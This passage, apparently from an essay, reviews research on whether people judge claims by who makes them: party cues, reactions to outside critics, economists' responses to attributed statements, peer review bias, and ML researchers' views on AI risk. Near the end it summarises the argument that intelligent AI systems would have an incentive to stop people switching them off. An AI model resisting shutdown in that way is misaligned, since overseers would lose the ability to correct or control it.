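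He expected the group's influence to be strong only when the matter is ambiguous and the group is relevant to it, and his students were committed partisans judging schemes they had never heard of. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two much larger experiments to find out what weakens the influence of a party's position. Giving people information about the policy weakened it, but getting them to think harder did not do so by itself. This fits the earlier finding that careful readers still followed their party, but it fits less well with the idea that people disregard a policy's content once they know their party's position.

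### Arguments that the leader opposes

People might follow their own side and still learn from its opponents. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested the two influences separately. In September 2021, more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden each gave their opinions on 5 of 24 policy issues. Before each question they saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither. Two of the researchers describe an example in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*. Some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found that techniques such as waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them were also told that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

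The message had about the same effect on people who knew that their leader disagreed with it as on everyone else. If loyalty closes people's minds, the message should have had less effect on them. The leader's position also moved people, often more than the message did, and the two effects added together. Suppose a message moves people four points towards its conclusion and the leader's opposition moves them six points away. People who see both will end up two points further away than if they had seen neither. A pollster who knew only this net change would think the message had failed or backfired, although it worked as well as it would have without the leader.

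One would expect this result from listeners who treat the leader's position and the argument as independent pieces of evidence and multiply their likelihood ratios, but it doesn't show that they gave either one the right weight. Brailey and Kelly, in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reanalysed the data and confirmed the results, which makes an error in the analysis unlikely. They did not collect new data. Participants in the original experiment saw only the leader's position, whereas in ordinary politics friendly commentators would also supply reasons for dismissing the argument.

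Economists have tried more directly to separate a leader's influence from that of the words. They found recordings in which Barack Obama and Donald Trump each spoke both for and against immigrants, and had an actor record the same words. Republicans and Democrats heard either a president or the actor. Hearing the president changed beliefs more than hearing the actor only when the president said something unexpected to members of his own party. Cohen's students similarly liked a scheme better when it was backed by a party they would have expected to oppose it. An insider's endorsement therefore seems to add most when it is unexpected, and little when members already know that their group holds the position.

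Researchers used this idea to promote vaccination against COVID-19, which many Republicans distrusted. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, found that endorsements by prominent party figures increased Republicans' intention to get vaccinated. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports an experiment that measured actual vaccinations rather than intentions. In October 2021, the researchers spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements showing a 27-second compilation of Trump's remarks about the vaccine. They estimated that the campaign led to 103 more vaccinations in the average county where it ran, or about 104,000 in all, at about a dollar each.

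That is a very good price if the estimate is right. But even if the advertisement had no effect, chance would produce an increase this large about one time in ten. The trial also doesn't show how much of any increase was due to Trump, because a doctor might have done as well in the same 27 seconds.

### When an outsider criticises the group

None of these messages accused the audience of anything. When a message does criticize a group, its members receive it worse from an outsider than from an insider, even when both use identical words. The social psychologists Matthew Hornsey, Tina Oppes and Alicia Svensson named this the intergroup sensitivity effect in 2002.

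In one experiment, Australians read an interview transcript in which the speaker called Australians uncultured, intolerant of Asians and racist towards Aboriginal people (*It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can*, University of Queensland, 2004). When the speaker was Australian, most readers agreed and only 5% strongly disagreed. When he was English, few agreed and half strongly disagreed. Readers also found the English speaker less likeable.

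Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested whether Australians take criticism of Australia better from other Australians because insiders know the country better. They varied how well the foreign critic knew Australia. A foreigner who had lived and worked there for several years met as much defensiveness as one who had never visited. Readers thought the insider, unlike the foreigners, meant his criticism to be constructive. In Hovland's terms, the outsider was less trusted, and expertise didn't make up for it.

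In *Shooting the messenger*, Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) varied both the quality of a critic's argument and whether the critic belonged to the readers' group. Argument quality affected how readers responded to insiders but not to outsiders. They called this conclusion "somewhat depressing" for outsiders who hope to reform a group.

This seems to contradict Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's finding that arguments work even when the audience's leader opposes them. One reason may be that they compared an argument with no argument, whereas Esposo and colleagues compared good arguments with bad ones, and a message can persuade people a little without their noticing how good it is. Another may be that the voters were judging policies and Hornsey's readers were judging an accusation, since a voter can decide that a tariff is a mistake without admitting anything about what kind of person she is.

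*Does time reduce resistance to out‐group critics?* (Hiew and Hornsey, 2010) tested for a sleeper effect, in which defensiveness toward outside critics would fade over a few weeks. Students received a criticism of their own faculty area from someone in the same area or a different one, and answered questions about it again three to four weeks later. By then they remembered little of what the critic had said, but the difference between their reactions to insiders and to outsiders had not significantly decreased. The outsider's criticism had also made them more biased in favour of their own group, but that increase wore off.

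The students' situation is closer than an Australian's to that of a researcher whose field is under attack, because the students had chosen their faculty and could leave it. But a result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a decline. Other psychologists consider most of the early experiments on the effect too small, and most of the evidence came from questionnaire ratings that had no consequences for the participants.

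### Loyalty or manners?

In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre (2019) showed 118 University of Wyoming students a comment saying that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity. The comment came from either another Wyoming student or a student at Colorado State, a nearby rival university. Participants had five minutes to respond and then solve as many anagrams as they could, so defending their group left less time for the anagrams.

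The students disagreed with the comment equally whether they thought it came from Colorado or Wyoming, so a measure of agreement alone would have shown no effect. But those who thought it came from Colorado spent 129 seconds answering it, compared with 90 for the others, and solved 3.7 anagrams, compared with 5.2. About a fifth of them attacked the commenter personally, which hardly any of the others did.

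The effect was smaller in later versions. It fell from 0.64 standard deviations to 0.32 with 153 German students who read that Europeans were arrogant and old-fashioned, and who could watch a funny cartoon after replying. It was 0.14, not statistically distinguishable from zero, when Wyoming students could earn lottery tickets by solving anagrams. In two more experiments, it disappeared after students could praise their group for an unrelated virtue. Thürmer and colleagues concluded that people were defending their group's reputation and stopped once they had secured it in another way.

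Another explanation is that people think it bad manners to criticise a group they don't belong to. Researchers can test this with people who have no stake in the criticism. In 2006 Robbie Sutton and colleagues had British participants read criticism of Australians, and the participants also preferred it from an Australian. They weren't defending their own group, so their reaction must have come from a view about who is entitled to criticise a group.

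Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, set out to show that both accounts were partly right. They predicted that bystanders would disapprove of outside critics in a questionnaire, but that only committed members of the criticised group would give something up to act on that disapproval. They preregistered the prediction and used a sample large enough to test it. They found the usual effect among members and an even larger one among bystanders, both in ratings and in what people gave up to act on them. People were also more sensitive to criticism of another group than to criticism of their own.

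This result is more credible because it contradicted the researchers' prediction, and it is strong evidence against the idea that the effect is mainly self-defence. The findings from Thürmer's two sets of experiments may still both be right. A rule of manners explains why strangers object to an outside critic, but it doesn't easily explain why praising their own group would stop students from arguing back, unless the praise also put them in a more forgiving mood.

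If people reject outside criticism to defend their identity, critics can reassure them that their group is in good standing. If they are enforcing a rule about who may criticise, critics need a recognised right to speak and should expect disapproval from onlookers as well as from the people they criticise. In either case, the reaction is weak evidence of whether the criticism is true.

### What people do afterwards

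Anna Rabinovich and Thomas Morton reported in 2015 that outside critics were better than insiders at getting people to say they would act in environmentally friendly ways. The outsiders did best when they blamed the group's failings on its norms and values instead of its circumstances. Rabinovich and Morton argue that outside criticism makes members worry about their group's image, which they can repair by behaving better.

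Other researchers had found the opposite, that people intended to do less in response to an outsider. Psychologists recently tested the question again in a preregistered study of racial groups in the United States. The 827 participants were students at two universities in Georgia and one in Texas. Each read part of an interview in which a man criticised the participant's racial group, for example by saying that European Americans had a serious problem with drug abuse. The man was either a member of that group or an outsider. Some outsiders first praised the group, and some also criticised their own group.

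The students rated how fair, legitimate and constructive his comments were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Critic | African American readers | European American readers | Latino American readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the reader's group | 3.88 | 4.16 | 3.83 |
| Outsider | 2.40 | 3.67 | 2.44 |
| Outsider who also criticises his own group | 2.79 | 3.56 | 2.60 |
| Outsider who praises the reader's group first | 3.24 | 4.36 | 3.61 |

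All three groups rated the outsider lower than the insider, by more than one standard deviation among African American and Latino students and by 0.41 standard deviations among European Americans. The students' stated willingness to do something about the problem, such as volunteering with an organisation that works to prevent drug abuse, did not reliably depend on who the critic was or how he put it.

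This doesn't settle whether Rabinovich and Morton were wrong. They found the advantage mainly when the critic blamed the group's own values, and several of the criticisms in the new experiment, such as the poor quality of food in some neighbourhoods, have causes outside the group. Students were already fairly willing to act, averaging 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5, which left critics limited room to increase that willingness. The researchers also discarded about a third of their 1,290 participants, many for finishing too fast or failing checks, and some of the remaining groups had only 35 to 45 people. Both teams measured what people said they would do, not whether they did it.

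In 2008, Hornsey and colleagues tested three ways to soften criticism between nations. Praising the group before criticizing it worked best. It made people less defensive, but it helped insiders as much as outsiders, so outsiders remained at a disadvantage. Outsiders also did better when they admitted that their own country had the same fault. Saying that the criticism applied only to some members of the group made no difference.

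In the experiment on race, praise helped in all three groups. Some of this effect is probably trivial, since the students were rating everything the man had said about their group, including the praise. Criticising his own group as well had no reliable effect. The researchers suspect that readers had already decided the outsider was prejudiced. He also accused his own group of different faults, whereas Hornsey's critic had accused both countries of failing to deal with racism. Critics may be more disarming when they admit that their own group shares the fault they are criticising.

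When softening worked, it improved what people thought of the critic and the comments, but in the experiment on race it did not make them more willing to act. There is therefore less reason to rely on it to change a group's behaviour than to get a polite hearing.

### The insider who dissents

Groups can be harder on their own members than on strangers, so outside critics who find a member of the group to speak for them may not get a better hearing. In the 1980s José Marques and colleagues found that people judged an unlikeable member of their own group more harshly than an equally unlikeable outsider, and a likeable member more warmly than an equally likeable outsider. They called this the black sheep effect. They proposed that a bad member, unlike a bad outsider, embarrasses the rest of the group, so the others condemn him to protect the group's reputation.

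Australians in Hornsey's experiments accepted criticism from a fellow Australian that they wouldn't accept from an Englishman. Marques's participants, however, condemned a member of their own group for conduct they would have overlooked in an outsider. How a group treats a dissenter probably depends on whether members think he is trying to help the group or betraying it. In the experiments by Hornsey and Imani, insiders had an advantage because people assumed that a member meant to be constructive. A member who seems to want to harm the group would lose that advantage.

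Several experiments suggest that the insider's advantage has limits. Hornsey and Imani found that experience did not help outsiders, but a lack of it could hurt insiders, so membership alone doesn't give a critic the right to an opinion. Thürmer and colleagues cite three studies in which the insider's advantage vanished or reversed when the criticism was very threatening to the group. An insider who says that the group has a bad habit may get a better hearing than an outsider would, but if he says that its main activity is shameful, he may get the same hearing or a worse one.

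The experimenters fixed membership with labels that readers couldn't easily dispute, such as being Australian or being a student at Wyoming. Membership of a profession or an intellectual community is looser, and people can take dissent as evidence that the dissenter no longer belongs, or never did. Marcus, for example, placed Coxon in the "Doomer" party after Coxon's years inside the leading AI companies. If colleagues reclassify a critic in this way, they react to him as an outsider, however good his credentials are. These experiments don't show how much a member can say before that happens, because in most of them the label couldn't change.

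## Do scientists judge a claim by who makes it?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, with no training in the subject they were judging. Scientists might do better, because they are trained to ask whether a claim fits the evidence, and many scientists think they ignore who made it. Javdani and Chang tested this on economists and found that the name attached to a claim affected how they judged it.

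Between October 2017 and April 2018, the researchers emailed people at economics departments, government agencies and think tanks in 19 countries. Of the 3,288 who started the online survey, 2,425 finished it, and about 92% of those were academics with a doctorate in economics. Each participant rated their agreement with the same 15 statements, in the same order, on a five-point scale. The researchers chose obscure passages, mostly by prominent mainstream economists, so that few participants would recognise the real author.

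For each statement, participants were randomly shown either a mainstream name or one further from the mainstream. The pairs included Adam Smith and Karl Marx, and Angus Deaton and Thomas Piketty. Each name came with a discipline, an employer and the title of a publication. The researchers chose titles such as *Rethinking Marxism* to make the difference in outlook obvious. A separate group of about 750 people saw no names.

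The 2019 discussion paper and the article published in 2023 give the same main results. Agreement averaged 3.6 with mainstream names. It was 0.26 points (0.22 standard deviations) lower with less mainstream names and 0.41 points (0.35 standard deviations) lower with no name. Both versions describe the effect of a less mainstream name as about a quarter of a standard deviation, which slightly overstates it. The discussion paper's estimates imply that the share of economists who agreed or strongly agreed fell from about 61% to 52% when the name was less mainstream. This gap is almost as large as the one in the invented example of the ML professor and the philosopher.

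Removing the name lowered agreement with all 15 statements, and replacing it with a less mainstream one lowered agreement with 12. Three of the less mainstream sources weren't economists, so they are the closest the experiment comes to a philosopher talking about AI. For these cases, the researchers chose statements that a scholar from the other discipline could judge as well as an economist could. Economists agreed less with a statement attributed to the political philosopher Michael Sandel instead of the economist Amartya Sen, and less with one attributed to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer instead of the economist Richard Thaler. But they agreed equally with the third statement whether it was attributed to Friedrich Hayek or Sigmund Freud.

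Javdani and Chang suggest that Hayek and Freud were too close ideologically to provoke a reaction. This is a guess made after seeing the result, and it is hard to reconcile with the gap between Deaton and Piketty, who are much closer to each other than Hayek and Freud are.

At the end of the survey, 82% of participants said that a claim or argument should be rejected only on the basis of its substance, while about 18% said that the author's views mattered too. A less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.22 standard deviations in the first group and 0.20 in the second. So asking economists how they judge claims wouldn't have shown which of them a name would affect. Cohen's students were similarly unable, or unwilling, to report their party's influence.

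The contradiction is weaker than it looks, though, because the question was about rejecting an argument, while the task was to rate one's agreement with a short statement. Someone can believe that a bad reputation never refutes an argument and still be more willing to accept an unsupported claim from a person with a good reputation.

### Were the economists being unreasonable?

Javdani and Chang considered two explanations. One, which they call unbiased updating, is that mainstream economists are more reliable, so participants sensibly gave their names more weight. The other is that participants gave those names more weight because they expected these economists to confirm what they already thought (ideological bias), or because they defer to famous people whatever their views (authority bias). The discussion paper describes three tests, and the researchers took all three to favour bias.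 The published article keeps only the test with the clearest conclusion in the main text and moves the other two to an online appendix.

One of the relegated tests used participants' confidence in their answers. Javdani and Chang reasoned that a more credible source should make people more confident in their judgement. Changing or removing the names did not affect confidence, so they concluded that credibility wasn't the explanation.

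But good evidence can make people less certain. If an economist thinks a statement has a 30% chance of being true, an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises her probability to 63%. She now leans towards agreeing, but she is less certain because her probability is closer to 50%. A colleague who started at 60% would rise to 86% and become more certain. Economists disagreed widely about these statements, so the increases and decreases in certainty could roughly cancel out.

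The other relegated test compared economists who worked in the area of a statement with those who didn't. Experts have firmer opinions, so a reasonable expert's opinion should shift less when the name changes. Changing the name shifted both groups' opinions equally. But the experts were only 0.12 standard deviations more confident than the others, so by this reasoning the difference between the groups should have been small too. Experts also know more about the people named, which gives them better grounds for trusting one over another. Javdani and Chang allowed that bias might make experts react as much as non-experts or more, so the test could hardly have counted against bias.

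They kept the test that split participants by politics. The table shows how much agreement fell, in standard deviations, compared with the same statements attributed to mainstream names.

| Economist's own politics | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Left | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Centre | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| Right | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Far right | −0.36 | −0.39 |

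The less mainstream sources were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones, and economists further to the right discounted them more. Removing the names had about the same effect on economists of all political views. Javdani and Chang argue that if mainstream sources were objectively more credible, all economists should discount the less mainstream ones by the same amount, regardless of their politics.

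That would be true if economists could look up each other's reliability. According to the published article, no objective measure of the sources' credibility exists. Without one, economists have to judge a source partly by whether they agree with it. A left-wing and a right-wing economist can reasonably differ about how much to trust a Marxist, like the two researchers who reached opposite opinions of the same speaker. The politics test therefore shows that the discount depends on what economists already believe, but not that they were wrong to apply it.

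The choice of statements is another reason to doubt that bias was the main cause. According to the discussion paper, most of them challenged some aspect of mainstream economics, because the researchers thought people would react more strongly to views they disliked. Such criticism is much more surprising from a mainstream economist than from a Marxist.

Suppose a mainstream economist would write a particular criticism with probability 0.3 if it were justified and 0.1 if it weren't, while for a long-standing critic the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the criticism is justified should end at 75% if it comes from the mainstream economist and 56% if it comes from the critic. This reader would look biased in the experiment despite having no ideology and no respect for fame. The probabilities are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend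 on the exact values.

One statement said that economics had made little progress in closing its gender gap and that the hurdles facing women were very real. Carmen Reinhart, a Harvard economist known for her work on financial crises, wrote it, but some readers were told it was by Diane Elson, who wrote *Male Bias in the Development Process*. Men agreed 0.175 points less when they thought Elson had written it, while women agreed just as much either way.

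Javdani and Chang think that women put ideology aside on a matter that affected them personally. Another possibility is that women could judge the statement from their own experience, while men had to rely on the author and thought Elson would have said it anyway. Either explanation could be right, and both concern only one statement out of fifteen.

Group loyalty alone does not easily explain the results among committed critics of the mainstream. If economists favour their own camp, those who call themselves heterodox should have agreed more with statements attributed to heterodox economists. Javdani and Chang found no sign of this among heterodox economists or those on the far left. These economists may be less partisan than their colleagues, or they may prefer their own side but also find criticism of the mainstream more convincing when a mainstream economist makes it.

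The discussion paper calculates that someone who had given ideological bias among economists only a 10% chance should raise that to about 92% after seeing the results. The arithmetic is right, but the 92% measures how sure one can be that names affect agreement. Reasonable updating would also produce such an effect, so its existence does little to favour bias as the explanation.

The experiment shows that names influence economists' judgements within economics, by about as much as they influence students with prior opinions in the persuasion experiments that Kumkale and colleagues pooled. The result for missing names is harder to interpret. In the earlier data, people found a message with no source about as persuasive as one from a credible source, whereas economists found it the least persuasive. But Javdani and Chang told only the participants who saw no names that the sources were being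 withheld so that they would judge the statements on content alone. That notice may have made them more critical.

The economists might simply have been careless and taken the peripheral route, since nothing depended on their answers. Javdani and Chang reply that participants spent as long on the survey when it showed mainstream names as when it showed less mainstream ones. This is weak evidence against carelessness, because each participant who saw names saw a mixture of both kinds.

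### Does training make names matter more?

Javdani and Chang (2025), in *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds*, reported that advanced economics students react to names more than beginners do, the opposite of what we would expect if scientific training taught people to ignore names. They surveyed 2,735 economics students in 10 countries, using 15 statements, in a survey similar to the economists' and run in the same months. Students' agreement fell by 0.16 standard deviations when a statement was attributed to a less mainstream name and by 0.35 when it had no name.

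| Students | Less mainstream name | No name | Said only substance should count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | about −0.09 | about −0.27 | 55% |
| Master's students | about −0.09 | about −0.27 | 62% |
| PhD students | −0.23 | −0.41 | 76% |

A less mainstream name lowered agreement among the PhD students about as much as among working economists, and more than twice as much as among younger students. The PhD students were also the most likely to say that only the substance of an argument should count. Politics also mattered more among them. According to IZA's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?* (2025), a summary by the German institute that issued the paper, a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.19 standard deviations among PhD students on the far left and by 0.64 among those on the far right.

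One statement, by the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, described the pressures in the profession that push economists to think alike. Three-quarters of the students agreed with it, but agreement fell by 0.16 standard deviations when it was attributed to Anwar Shaikh, a prominent critic of the mainstream.

Javdani and Chang propose two reasons why PhD students differed from the rest. Longer exposure to mainstream teaching may strengthen the preference for mainstream names, and students who dislike the mainstream may leave before they reach a doctorate. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through their studies.

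A simpler explanation is that PhD students know who these people are. A name can't affect someone who has never heard of it, except through the short description beside it. Learning a field includes learning whose work has proved reliable, so PhD students should rely on names more than beginners do. Some of what they learn about reputations will be accurate and some will be their teachers' prejudice, and we can't tell from the size of the effect how much of each they have learned.

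Either way, the study is evidence against the idea that training makes scientists indifferent to who is speaking. How economists are trained, or who enters the field, may also matter. When a statement was attributed to a less mainstream name, agreement fell by 0.25 standard deviations among economists who had majored in economics and by 0.15 among those who had majored in computer science or engineering. The second group was small, so the difference could be due to chance, and because people choose their own degrees, it may not come from the training.

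The differences between branches of economics are more suggestive. The average reaction to a less mainstream name was 0.33 standard deviations among macroeconomists and 0.11 among economists who study the discipline's history, methods or alternatives to the mainstream. Macroeconomics was also the only branch in which a less mainstream name clearly did worse than no name, 0.33 against 0.20. Macroeconomists have long been divided into rival schools, so readers may infer from a name which side the author is on as well as how much the author knows.

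### What reviewers do when they can see the author

Survey answers have no consequences, but scientists also judge one another's work in peer review, where careers are at stake. Reviewers read a paper and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. They know who wrote the paper under single-blind review but not under double-blind review. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so comparing the two systems at a computer science conference is the closest available test of how ML researchers might treat a colleague's claims.

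In *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared the two kinds of review at a conference on web search and data mining, a field that uses a great deal of ML. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, and each of the 500 submitted papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't.

Among papers that the blind reviewers had rated equally good, the odds of a favourable recommendation from the reviewers who saw names were about 1.6 times as high for papers with a famous author or from a top university, and 2.1 times as high for papers from a top company. A paper that would otherwise have a 20% chance of a favourable recommendation would have about a 29% chance with a famous author and a 34% chance if it came from a top company.

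Before reviewing began, reviewers could request papers that interested them, and authors' names influenced these requests too. Reviewers who saw the names requested about 22% fewer papers than those who did not, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. An unknown author therefore loses some of the most interested readers before anyone has considered the work, though choosing papers this way may be sensible for a busy person.

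Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the statistical method used by Tomkins and his colleagues could find bias where none existed. The method measured each paper's quality by its blind reviewers' scores, which are noisy with only two or so reviewers. If famous authors write better papers on average, any quality that the blind scores miss will look like favouritism towards them. Letting reviewers see names while choosing papers can also distort the comparison. These criticisms make the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't show that there was no effect.

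A later experiment avoids the problem by using a single paper. For *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper for a journal. Vernon Smith, who has a Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher, wrote the paper together. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

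About 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting the paper when they thought it was Smith's, 48% when it was anonymous, and 65% when they thought it was Inoua's. More than 20% recommended accepting it under Smith's name and fewer than 2% under Inoua's. More people also agreed to review the paper when it carried Smith's name. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's famous name helped the paper roughly as much as Inoua's unknown name hurt it.

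This effect is far bigger than any that Javdani and Chang found, although the reviewers had the whole paper and were supposed to assess it. It comes from one paper with an extreme contrast between its authors, so it shows how large the effect of a name can be, not how large it usually is. Reviewers may also have read the same passage differently, since an unconventional method can look like a considered choice by a Nobel laureate and a mistake by a beginner.

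The reviewers may have had some reason to consider the author's reputation, since a reviewer can't rerun every calculation and a Nobel laureate is probably less likely than a novice to have made an elementary error. But a journal's editors already know the author's reputation, and they ask for a review to learn something more. If the reviewers' opinions follow the reputation, they add no more than Goldman's blind followers do. Publication then makes the author more famous, and readers who take it as independent confirmation count the same reputation twice.

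These results concern status more than membership in a field. Inoua and Smith were both economists, and reviewers at a computer science conference mostly judge other computer scientists. If fame makes this much difference within a field, there is no reason to expect peers to treat one another's claims equally. An unknown ML researcher who makes an AI risk claim may therefore gain less credibility from being a peer than Hinton does.

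### Judges, psychologists and the limits of expertise

Research on judges gives more encouraging evidence about professionals. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether legal training stops people from deciding cases according to their cultural values. They gave 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public problems that required them to interpret a law.

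In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert nature reserve had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that they were for workers building a fence to keep migrants out. The purpose had no bearing on whether the containers counted as litter, but the answers of members of the public depended on whether they were likely to sympathise with the people who had left them.

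The judges' and lawyers' answers did not vary in this way, but law students were only slightly less biased than the public. Although the judges set their values aside for a question about litter, they divided along cultural lines just as other Americans did when the researchers asked about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana.

Kahan and his co-authors explain this with the hypothesis that expertise is limited to its own domain. Years of training and practice teach professionals to recognise, quickly and without deliberate effort, which features of a familiar kind of problem matter. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this ability "situation sense" in judges. Colleagues tend to agree because they have learned the same thing. The ability doesn't make a person less biased in general. When a judge considers a question that legal training doesn't cover, the judge reasons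 like anyone else with the same values.

This would explain why judges disagreed about climate change, which they wouldn't have done if expertise protected people against all bias. It would also explain why judges weren't the most biased readers of the littering law, as they would have been if expertise made people better at defending whatever they already think.

The evidence covers less than the hypothesis claims. Participants considered only two legal problems, and the study compared people who had chosen different careers, so lawyers may have differed from the public before they studied law. The law students' results suggest that training or practice makes the difference, but the students may also have differed from people who go on to become judges. A sample of 253 judges could also miss a small bias. The study did not test whether judges' answers depended on who presented the argument.

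Psychologists have similarly resisted bias when judging their own field's evidence. In the 2010s, researchers repeated many well-known psychology experiments with larger samples, and several famous effects shrank or disappeared. In *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs about Effect Sizes after Replication Studies*, McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) asked research psychologists to estimate the size of various effects before and after four of these projects reported their results.

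The psychologists McDiarmid and colleagues studied changed their estimates toward the new results, about as much as they had predicted. They were no more critical of a replication when dismissing it would have preserved their previous opinion. The study also found no evidence that people with a personal investment in an effect changed their estimates less. One would expect the opposite from scientists protecting their reputations or their group.

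The psychologists changed their beliefs less than a Bayesian model implies they should have if they trusted the results. Either they gave the replications too little weight, or they did not fully trust them, which could be reasonable for someone who knew of a flaw. They also knew that the researchers would ask them again, and may have felt some obligation to match the predictions they had recorded about changing their minds. Still, the study is direct evidence that scientists revise their beliefs about their own subject when the data are clear.

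The economists were judging economics, yet their answers still varied with the names attached to the statements and with their own politics. The hypothesis therefore survives only in a narrower form, in which the protection that training gives depends on the kind of question as well as the subject. Judges have an accepted way of reading a statute, and psychologists accept that a large replication is better evidence about an effect than a small original study. Economists have no agreed procedure for deciding whether their profession treats women fairly or whether its methods are hidden ideology, and Javdani and Chang deliberately chose complicated statements of that sort.

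Peer review is harder to explain, because reviewers have accepted methods for checking a proof or an experiment, yet authors' names still affected their judgements. Perhaps they relied on names for the parts of the judgement that have no such method, such as whether a result is interesting or important enough to publish. Neither of the two experiments tested this. Another possibility is that training may protect people against the influence of cultural values but not of professional status, which is more closely related to a paper's quality.

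The narrower version depends on whether a field has tested methods for answering a question, not on whether it claims the question as its own. ML researchers have good methods for finding out whether one model scores higher than another, but no comparably good methods for estimating the chance that a future system escapes human control.

### Do peers change what professionals do?

People can agree with a statement without changing how they work, and medical researchers have studied how to change working habits more than anyone else. Doctors often keep using a treatment for years after good evidence against it has appeared. One remedy is to recruit a local opinion leader, a practitioner whom colleagues name as someone they respect and turn to for advice, to teach them the new recommendations.

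In a trial published in 1991, Jonathan Lomas and colleagues tried to get doctors in Ontario to follow a guideline that encouraged letting more women attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean section. Doctors at some hospitals received reports on their own departments' practice, while at others an opinion leader taught them about the guideline. After two years the reports had made no difference, but the rate of vaginal births was 85% higher where an opinion leader had been involved. The trial included only 16 hospitals, so the exact figure is uncertain.

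Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 trials of this kind in *Local Opinion Leaders*. In the typical trial, opinion leaders raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the recommended practice by about 11 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3.5 to 14.6 points. This is a useful improvement in what doctors did, rather than in what they said they believed.

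The trials don't isolate the effect of being a peer, however. An opinion leader can visit a ward, answer questions and draw on knowledge of the local obstacles to following a guideline, while an outsider with a leaflet can't. Several trials combined opinion leaders with other measures. To separate the effect of the messenger from that of the method, a researcher would have to send outsiders to teach in the same way for the same length of time. The medical profession also already supported the recommendations, so the opinion leaders were helping colleagues adopt an accepted conclusion, rather than persuading them that medicine itself was dangerous.

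Respected insiders may also slow a field down. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) investigated this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared what happened next in their specialities with what happened in those of similar scientists who lived.

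After a star scientist died, former collaborators published fewer papers in the star's speciality, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were more likely than usual to become very highly cited. Many came from outside the speciality, so the increase did not come mainly from the star's old competitors.

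A star's early death is largely unrelated to what is happening in the field, so it is reasonable to think that the death caused the change. It is less clear how the living star had kept outsiders away. When they died, few of the 452 stars had editorial or grant-making roles that would have let them block rivals. Azoulay and his colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a prominent leader in the leader's own area, and that the leader's allies sometimes discouraged them after the death. Outsiders were less likely to enter specialities in which the star's collaborators were closely connected or controlled funding and publication.

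The study measures which papers appeared, so it can't show whether the field rejected outsiders' ideas or outsiders never approached it. The outsiders were also working life scientists with laboratories and publications who lacked only a connection to the star, so they were closer to the field than a philosopher is to ML.

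## How have machine learning researchers responded to AI risk claims?

No study has yet shown ML researchers the same AI risk claim under different names, the method Javdani and Chang used with economists. The direct evidence consists of one set of interviews, one small study of what researchers like to read, a forecasting tournament, several surveys and many public statements. ML researchers now give higher odds of catastrophe than they did in 2022, and some of those in the small study wanted to hear about the risk from people in their own field. It is hard to tell whether that preference helps explain the higher odds.

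### Talking to an outsider

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who did not work in ML, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest ML conferences. Gates presented two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

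The researchers were split on both arguments. Those who rejected them often said that nobody would design a system's objective so badly, that testing and human oversight would catch the problem before release, or that ordinary progress would solve it. Many assumed that companies or governments were already dealing with it. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

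Gates contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, and 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, while 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Thirty people said at some point that humanity would never build advanced general AI, but before the conversation ended, 9 of them estimated when it might arrive.

These are impressive results for a single conversation with someone from outside the field, but they are self-reports, given to the person who had interviewed the researchers. "A lasting effect" could also be in either direction, so a researcher who became more confident that the arguments fail could truthfully say yes. Gates had no control group, and some interviewees would probably have revised their views by the autumn anyway, because Google announced PaLM, a language model that impressed many researchers, in April 2022.

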